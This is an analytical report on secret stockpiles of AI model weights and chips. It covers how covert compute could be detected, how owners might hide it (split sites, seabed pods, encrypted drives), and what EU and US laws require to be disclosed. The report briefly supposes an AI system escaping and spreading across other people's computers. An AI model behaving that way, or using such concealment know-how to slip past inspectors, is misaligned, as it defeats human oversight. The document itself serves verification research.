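Soviet leaders hid biological weapons work inside institutions that also did civilian work. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work with germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. About a year later the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines, medicines and other biological products. Its institutes did make these products, but several also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The organisation eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

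The Soviet bioweapons plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was itself a kind of reserve. Its purpose was to start mass production if war seemed near, so it did not need to hold a large stock of weapons. Ken Alibek, who ran the plant in the 1980s and later moved to the United States, claimed that it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of receiving the order. An inspector who counted only finished weapons would have missed this capacity. Similarly, an inspector who checks only whether an AI reserve's chips are busy today would miss what the reserve could do later.

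Western governments had suspicions but little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the organisation's sites. They saw equipment for testing germs in the air, which their hosts said was for defence. A country that fears a biological attack needs such equipment, so the visitors could not disprove this just by looking at it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992.

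Biopreparat hid its weapons work for about 16 years because its buildings, equipment and staff had believable civilian uses. AI companies have even better cover, since their ordinary business uses everything a weapons programme or a reserve would need. But the Soviet state could stop its scientists from travelling and imprison those who talked. AI researchers in most countries change jobs freely and talk to former colleagues, so a company would struggle to keep a programme of that size secret for so long.

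Biopreparat and Fordow are also a biased sample, because people remember the reserves that turned out to be something else. The US government kept a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia for about 30 years. Its caretakers posed as the hotel's television repairmen and kept the equipment and medicines up to date. When the *Washington Post* revealed the bunker in 1992, it was still the shelter its builders had intended, and the government gave it up. A reserve can therefore be genuine even if it is secret and regularly updated. However, the Greenbrier's purpose was easier to believe because its bunk beds and canned food couldn't be turned into a weapon.

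### Models that outsiders never see

Ordinary AI development already produces much hidden capability. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that an internal model had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for some 90 years. OpenAI had been training the model only since 28 August and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship.

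In October the company published 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody had independently verified the claims as a whole. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day and revised 14 others. But a computer had checked the proof about fluids, so the model's ability was not in serious doubt.

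People outside OpenAI learned of this ability only because the company chose to publish. It had started the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two famous problems. Without those rumours, the model might have stayed unknown for longer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was working to release the model responsibly, but gives no date.

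The project also suggests how much research a reserve could do just by running a model. The group that found the proof used about 10,000 AI agents at once and took 88 hours. OpenAI was still training the model and moved the agents to a newer version during the effort, so a model that stayed the same might have needed longer or failed. If one copy of a model can handle 100 tasks at a time and needs 16 chips, as earlier sections assumed, 10,000 agents would need 1,600 chips. OpenAI has not said how large the model is, so the true number could be much higher. Even so, a reserve of 10,000 chips might support a similar effort on AI research instead of mathematics. Its owner could truthfully say that the reserve only ran an existing model, even if that model was designing the next one.

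Some discoveries reach the government before they reach the public. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive networks to upgrade their encryption immediately. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. An official said the weaknesses were different from a finding Anthropic had published that week, but would not name the companies.

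The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, a joint statement by the NSA and two other government offices denied that recent AI advances posed an immediate and widespread threat to encryption. Outsiders could not judge which description was more accurate because nobody had published the details.

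Both cases make it harder to identify a covert programme, because outsiders don't reliably know what developers normally keep to themselves. Finding an unreleased model on a company's servers does almost nothing to prove that such a programme exists. The encryption case also suggests a better way to handle secrets. The companies sensibly kept the weaknesses from the public, because criminals could exploit them, but told the authorities. The owner of a reserve who tells nobody in authority cannot claim to follow the same practice.

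### Signs of storage and development

Storing a model and developing one leave different traces. The table compares the signs of a frozen reserve with those of a programme building a stronger model, and gives the most an observer could conclude from each sign.

| Sign | Frozen reserve | Development programme | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Almost none, apart from brief tests | Near full capacity for weeks | Long heavy use rules out a frozen reserve. Low use rules out large training runs but not small experiments |
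| Incoming data | None after sealing | Training data, code and test results | Repeated deliveries rule out a frozen reserve. Their absence proves little if the model can generate its own data |
| Staff | Guards, technicians and custodians | AI researchers and engineers as well | Researchers who stay for months suggest development. Their absence proves less as AI takes over their work |
| New chips | Replacements for broken parts | Larger or more powerful clusters | Growth proves that the owner wants more capacity, not why |
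| Stored weights | Same fingerprint every time | New or altered weights | A change proves that someone has replaced or modified the model. A match does not rule out another copy elsewhere |

Electricity use gives the clearest evidence about large training runs. Ten thousand H100s running at full power use about 7,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. They use 240, or about 3% as much, if the owner only switches them on one day a month for testing. The difference would be easy to see on a meter. But eight chips running all month use less than 6 megawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the full amount, and the power used by lights and air conditioning could hide that.

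The pattern of power use can also help show what chips are doing. Chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while a public service's power use varies with its users' daily routine. Scher describes software that could classify a cluster's work from its power draw and memory use. This works best if the owner cooperates, since someone determined to deceive inspectors could run extra calculations to disguise the pattern.

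A refreshed reserve is much harder to classify than a frozen one because, like a development programme, it receives data and new chips. The amount of data delivered may help to distinguish the two. A trillion-weight model takes up about one terabyte, while the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3 would take up about 60. An owner who declared two deliveries of one terabyte a year would have to explain a delivery of 60. But drives holding 60 terabytes fit in a briefcase, so such a delivery could be hard to detect, and the most valuable delivery might be a few pages of code that describe a better training method.

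For now, researchers are harder to replace than drives. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, few enough that intelligence services could notice when a group of them disappeared from public work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Watching for missing researchers will become less useful if AI systems take over most AI research, because a covert programme would then need chips but hardly any people.

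### Finding out what a site is for

Scher's paper catalogues 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research under an international agreement, eight of them aimed at covert projects. It does not discuss reserves and mostly concerns detecting forbidden work, including at undeclared sites. Several of the eight would catch both reserves and development programmes. A sting operation, for example, might offer chips to anyone willing to buy them secretly, and the owner of a reserve would have as much reason to accept as a covert developer. Financial records could show that someone bought 10,000 chips, but not what the buyer meant to do with them.

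Whistleblowers are more useful because they may know what a hidden site is for as well as where it is. Scher considers them and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A guard could report that a hidden site exists, but it would take a researcher or a senior manager such as Pasechnik to explain the work done there.

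Interviews and searches could then test the owner's story. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a development programme usually leaves records of failed runs, code changes and plans. A frozen reserve should have little more than an inventory, a visitors' log and instructions for an emergency. Finding thousands of experiment logs would be good evidence of development, but finding none would be weaker evidence of storage, since the owner might have erased them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, though none has ever done so, and Scher proposes something similar for AI.

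Polygraphs would add little, because scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. That is reasonable when someone denies knowing of any secret site, but it helps less when a custodian sincerely believes the site is only a reserve. Such a mistake is possible, since many Biopreparat employees saw only their own part of the work.

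Public tests of AI models could reveal the results of some covert work. If an agreement froze training and research, a model that suddenly improved would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. Without such a freeze, jumps in ability are normal and would not suggest a violation. Evaluators also need access to the model, so this method misses any programme that never releases one.

Covert developers may also reveal themselves when they need more computing power. Scher expects them to run small experiments in secret and then look for a large cluster on which to train the final model. Inspectors monitoring the large clusters could review the code for undeclared methods. A genuine reserve develops no new methods, so tracing an undeclared method back to a hidden site would be strong evidence of development there. The check fails if the hidden site has enough chips to do the final training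 itself.

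## How much compute could be kept hidden?

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is probably about the smallest that outsiders can reliably find, and only if nobody is trying to hide it. A determined state might conceal up to ten times as many chips. Both figures come from research on running data centres, while a reserve would be switched off nearly all the time. Being switched off would remove some of the signs that reveal a data centre, but the owner would still have to buy, house and maintain the chips.

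*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI by controlling chips. Any such scheme has to supervise the chips inspectors know about, track newly made ones, and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

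### Tracing chips from factory to owner

Investigators can start from the factories because there are so few. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Investigators can therefore find most buyers through the sales records of chipmakers and distributors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that this would give some assurance even against secret state projects, since they probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that customs data can help track chips across borders.

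Even secret purchases can become public. According to a machine-written summary from the OECD, *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), news reports in May 2026 revealed that the US government had approved a secret $9 billion package of AI chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies such as the NSA and the CIA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud company, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified. A foreign analyst reading the story would have learned roughly how much compute to look for, but not where it was.

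Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

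The limit is very approximate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisation corrected a mistake in how it subtracted the chips owned by Oracle, a large cloud company. The mistake had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. That remainder is a worldwide total, and most of it probably belongs to small businesses and universities that nobody has counted, so a single hidden cluster of that size is very unlikely.

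The AI Futures Project, which has published a scenario for a deal between the United States and China, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips using the manufacturers' customer records. By Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, enough for 30 reserves of 10,000.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The data centres that Epoch AI has mapped individually hold only 15% of the world's frontier chips, or about 3 million. At least 12.7 million others have a known owner but are not on that map, partly because Epoch AI set out to map only the largest sites. A large AI company could move 10,000 of its own chips into a reserve, and they would still appear under its name in the accounts. They would be less than 0.1% of the chips with known owners,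 far too few to show up in an outside estimate. To find them, an inspector would have to go through the company's purchases and count the chips at each site.

### Finding the building

Satellite images can show where a large data centre is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as features that distinguish AI data centres when seen from above. Building permits often give the address. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the walls.

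In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. This result is the main basis for the 10,000-chip threshold, since 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

Smaller data centres are harder to recognise because they use the same cooling equipment as other buildings. Large cooling towers make economic sense only for sites above 5 to 10 megawatts.

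| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
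| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have units of this kind |

Four missed sites are very little evidence for a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis, which shows that sites can be detected at 10 megawatts but not that smaller ones can't be. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods they don't publish. The threshold could also be too optimistic for a search of a whole country, which could produce many false alarms. In a country with five million commercial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give investigators 5,000 innocent sites to check.

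More compute will also fit under the threshold as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years, with no extra cooling equipment on the roof.

Electricity records are another way to look for hidden compute, because a busy data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company can easily see a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can have one too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A 1-megawatt data centre has a load like that of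 a cold-storage warehouse, and there are millions of loads of 100 kilowatts.

Investigators need the power company's help to see electricity records, and an owner who generates power on site may not appear in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so a state might be able to power even a large site covertly. Sites on the public grid are easier to spot because their transmission lines are visible in satellite images. According to the treaty proposal, it is unlikely that any large data centre currently relies on buried lines.

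### When somebody tries to hide it

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. This range is based on judgement rather than measurement, and they describe the uncertainty as large.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case in which a state puts 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The site would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and occupy perhaps 75 to 100 steel pods. Once it was running, satellites would probably not detect the water it warmed along most open coasts. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

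The state would find it harder to conceal the construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Commercial ships also carry transponders that reveal their position. Few shipyards can make the pods. Repairs would bring ships back repeatedly, because large clusters often break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

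Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to hide compute underground, and better still to use an ordinary industrial building. Equipment arrives there in normal deliveries, staff attract no attention, and technicians can walk up to a broken machine. Such a building may be easier to find once it is running, but little about its construction would look odd.

Intercepting communications is unlikely to help much in finding a hidden training cluster. Most of the cluster's distinctive traffic stays inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Ground sensors can detect vibration from fans and compressors, even those underground, but someone has to place them near a site that is already under suspicion.

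People who know about a hidden site could also reveal it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates people as a highly practical source of information. Besides employees, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a site has an independent 1% chance of revealing it each year, the chance that the secret gets out within five years is about 40% when ten people know and 92% when 50 do. The 1% rate is invented, and careful owners can do much better. The bunker under the Greenbrier hotel, for example, stayed secret for about 30 years. But the calculation suggests that, apart from any difference in heat or power, a small reserve is easier to hide because fewer people know about it.

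### The evidence from smuggling

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape official notice. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have to deceive the manufacturer, the authorities or both. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that they had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

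Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first was to add up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

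Epoch AI then discounted the doubtful allegations and allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed. It assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, since a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

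The other method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It gave a median of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates used some of the same cases and news reports.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI also cites a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, and all three ranges overlap.

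Later figures are further evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't give a new total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a finding from 17 September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. The April estimate already covers those years, so this figure can help check that estimate but can't be added to it. Also in September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth only about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

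The median estimate is 66 times the size of a 10,000-chip reserve, so the estimate's uncertainty could easily hide a reserve that small. Checks on individual buyers can also fail. Allen testified to Congress that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming have deceived inspectors about which servers they still had.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from everyone. Selling them is legal within China, and dealers there advertise to find customers, which is how reporters could count them. The US government may also know more than outside analysts do. In *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, an American official said that the US government knew DeepSeek had obtained banned chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is less confident, and expresses only the hope that the US government keeps a credible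 secret estimate of China's total.

The owner of a reserve might not need smugglers. An American company could buy 10,000 chips legally, in its own name, and conceal only where it put some of them. That would involve fewer people than smuggling and no front companies, so the share of smuggling that investigators detect may be a poor guide to the share of reserves they would find.

### Chips that are switched off

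*How to Catch a GPU* does not cover stores of idle chips, so their detectability must be inferred from how each detection method works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), one of the few works to mention stored chips, suggests looking for them with satellites and by tracking who buys equipment for running data centres. But a chip that is switched off draws no power and gives off no heat, so heat sensors and electricity records would reveal a reserve only when its owner tested it.

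March 2026 drone images from the vendor SynMax show a finished 50-megawatt building in Vineland with all its cooling equipment in place. The building had a reported start date of October 2025, but SynMax judged from its thermal signature that it was not operating. A thermal reading is evidence about whether machines are running, but it can't establish whether there are any chips inside.

The Vineland building was still easy to find because cooling equipment is visible whether or not it is running. Clymer's program also searched for the appearance of data centres, not their heat. A reserve of 10,000 chips that its owner could switch on within hours would need 10 megawatts of cooling and a grid connection or generators of matching capacity. If the chips were all in one building, satellite images would be nearly as likely to reveal them as if they were in constant use.

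The owner could make the chips harder to detect by storing them without cooling. Ten thousand chips make up 1,250 servers, which would fit in a warehouse that looked like any other. But someone would have to install power, cooling and network cables before the chips could run, and that could take months. A store like this might help a country replace data centres that a rival had sabotaged, but it would be nearly useless against an AI system that was spreading by the hour.

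Splitting the reserve among several buildings is a more practical way to keep it ready and hard to find. Each copy of a trillion-weight model needs only 16 chips, so the owner could put 1,000 chips in each of ten buildings and lose little except fast communication between the copies. Each building would need about a megawatt of cooling, as many hotels and hospitals do. 404 Media quotes a warning from Epoch AI that data centres smaller than 100 megawatts may be too obscure to find and could together hold a significant amount of compute. The whole reserve would use about 10 megawatts.

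But each extra building adds to the risk of theft, and investigators who found one could trace the others through shared suppliers, owners or technicians.

A reserve might be easier to hide inside a large data centre than in any separate building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes chips hidden in secret rooms at declared sites, or in areas that supposedly contain none. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, another 10,000 would increase the power and cooling needed by only a tenth. Inspectors could check the building against its plans, and search and install cameras in areas that should contain no chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking for hidden rooms and reviewing suppliers' records, because data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips. But a reserve inside the main data centre would be of little use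 to an owner who fears sabotage or an escaped AI.

### The traces a reserve would still leave

Buying the chips is hard to hide. One smuggling case on Epoch AI's list involves about 10,000 H100-equivalents worth $250 million. A company that spent that much would have to record it in its accounts, where auditors, lenders and tax officials could see it. Large orders can also attract the manufacturer's attention. In another case, a broker arranged a $120 million order that was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. But if a company already buys hundreds of thousands of chips, the purchase of a reserve could look like one of its routine orders.

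Housing the chips creates another set of records, such as leases, building permits and applications for a grid connection. For a site that draws a megawatt or less, these records are routine and unlikely to start an investigation, but they become useful once something else has raised suspicion. An investigator might ask why a company with no customers nearby rents a building with a megawatt of cooling.

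Idle chips need less maintenance than busy ones. At the rate Meta recorded, 10,000 chips would have about 140 interruptions a month if they ran continuously, and about five if they ran for one day a month. Machines may also last well if nobody disturbs them. Teague and colleagues describe a Microsoft experiment in which 864 servers spent two years in a sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule off Orkney. Less than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Those servers contained no AI chips, which run hotter and need far more cabling, so the result is only suggestive. Still, a technician who visited once a month might keep most of a reserve working.

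Replacing the chips exposes the owner much more than keeping the old ones. New generations appear every 12 to 18 months, so someone who bought each one would place three to five large orders in five years, and would have to move new machines in and old ones out each time. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend, an owner who kept replacing chips would struggle to buy them unnoticed, while one who kept the original chips would need only spare parts. The hardest reserve to find would therefore be one whose owner bought the chips before tracking began and never replaced them, but it would also be the first to become obsolete.

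All of these methods detect chips, so they would not find stored weights. A drive in a safe uses no power, needs no cooling and costs too little to stand out in financial accounts. If the owner has encrypted it, even an inspector who opened the safe would see only random-looking data. The developer's security logs might show that someone had copied the model, but the developer controls those logs. Otherwise, only the people who made or guard the copy could reveal it.

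An owner could therefore hide only the weights and plan to run them on publicly known chips, leaving no hidden compute for inspectors to find. In an emergency, though, the custodians would need a working data centre that they could trust, and they may be retrieving the weights because they lack one.

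## Would present law require a reserve to be disclosed?

If outsiders can't find a reserve, they may have to rely on its owner to report it. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue trains a frontier model, never releases it, and locks the weights in a building with 10,000 switched-off chips. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but none clearly requires the company to report this reserve. Most of the duties in these laws begin when a developer offers a model to others or uses it, and this company has done neither.

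### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will cross it. On its own, this rule would give the Commission early notice of almost every frontier model, including one the developer meant to keep in reserve.

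But the duty applies only to a "provider", which for models means a developer that places one on the EU market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point. A company that never intended to release its model in the EU can therefore argue that it has nothing to notify. If it planned a release, notified the Commission and then cancelled the release, the Commission would know about the model but not about the store. This could easily happen with a model shelved as late as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

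The exclusion might end on the day custodians open the reserve. According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The preamble makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Hunting an escaped AI through other people's computers would probably not qualify for that exception. The company would then have to notify the Commission during the emergency.

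Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are little use against a reserve if the Commission doesn't know to ask about it, and the owner could argue that an unreleased model is outside the Act. The public would learn even less. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but developers make their disclosures under the Act directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

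The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to what an inspector would want. Its security measures include a register of every device and location where a model's weights are stored. Signatories also agree to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. A signatory that kept a secret copy of a model it sells in Europe would violate the Code by leaving that copy off the register. But the register stays inside the company, and the Code covers only models that the Act covers.

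### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing the model with an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it. The company in the example would not have to publish a report on its model while it kept the model stored.

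Two other duties do extend to unreleased models. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition expressly includes risks from storing a model. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, and the developer must follow it. But it can describe general practices without listing models or sites. The developer can also redact details for security reasons if it explains in general terms what it removed and why.

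Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The law doesn't define internal use, but presumably a rehearsal with the stored model would count and leaving it switched off would not. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

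California law counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied the reserve's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. Once someone was hurt, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. To discover it, though, the company would have to connect the injury to the stolen model, which might be in another country by then.

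An employee could still report the reserve. The law protects staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job involves managing the risk of safety incidents. A security engineer would probably qualify. A guard who knew only that the building existed might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations and so might not apply if the reserve broke no law.

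### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same threshold and confidential summaries as California's law and a similar framework, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an earlier version would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model trained to break into networks would probably have met that test. The amended Act uses California's definition, so developers have to report a theft only if it leads to somebody being hurt.

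The Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's law has no such express limit (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A model trained in Texas and stored in Nevada would fall outside the New York Act. Even a model stored in New York might fall outside it if a court decided that a switched-off model isn't "operating".

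New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, listing their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. None of these details would reveal a reserve. However, the statement must also include whatever information the state's new AI office asks for. The office could perhaps request a list of stored models, though a developer might challenge the request in court.

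Illinois is the most likely of the three states to expose a reserve. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026 and that yearly outside audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer follows the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights. To test that explanation, an auditor would naturally ask where the weights are.

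The auditor might still miss the reserve. The Act doesn't let the auditor search buildings, so the auditor depends on what the company hands over, and the company could argue that an idle reserve isn't relevant. The company can also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. If the auditor did find the reserve, the public and the state might not learn of it, because the company publishes the audit report with redactions and sends the state the redacted version too.

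The table applies all four sets of rules to the example, assuming that the model has enough of a link to New York.

| Event | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company stores the model and never runs it | Probably nothing to report, unless it planned a release in the EU | General security practices in its framework | As in California | As in California, with an outside auditor from 2028 |
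| It runs the model in a rehearsal | Probably nothing, if the use is purely internal | Confidential summary of any risk assessment | As in California | As in California |
| Someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days under the Code, if the Act covers the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The stolen model causes a death | Report to the Commission, if the Act covers the model | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

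### Government reserves and classified contracts

Most of these duties do not apply if a government owns the reserve. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The New York and Illinois laws define a "person" as nongovernmental, and all three states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

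A company holding a reserve for the US government would have more duties than the government, but it could avoid many of them. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so if a classified contract forbade the company to mention the reserve, the company could leave it out of its summaries to the state. Illinois has no matching clause, but developers there can redact published documents to protect national security. An auditor without a security clearance also could not lawfully see classified files. These exemptions cover only what the contract covers, so a company could not use one classified project to justify hiding a second reserve that it kept for itself.

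A secret government reserve might still have some outside oversight. Federal law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees of Congress informed of intelligence activities, and the Pentagon has to report its most restricted programmes to the defence committees. For a few of these programmes, it can limit the details to the committees' leaders. So a handful of legislators might know about a reserve unknown to the public. But these rules work only if officials obey them. In 1986 the Reagan administration hid its arms sales to Iran from the intelligence committees for months.

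### American rules that never took hold

The United States came closest to a register of reserves in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report who owned and held the weights and what measures protected them. It also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location. These rules would have covered the stored weights in the example but not the chips, because 10,000 H100s reach only about 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

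In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department never finalised the rule. The rule might have exposed a foreign government that rented chips to build up a reserve, but not an American company or anyone who bought their own chips. A foreign customer could also have rented chips to run a finished model without being reported, because the reporting requirement covered only training.

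A year later the department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. American companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of their most capable closed models to most countries, and overseas data centres would have had to meet security standards to store them. A company that wanted a reserve abroad, safe from a disaster at home, would often have had to tell the government. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Like the cloud proposal, the rule was meant to keep AI away from foreign rivals, so it would not have applied to a reserve inside the United States.

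### The White House accord

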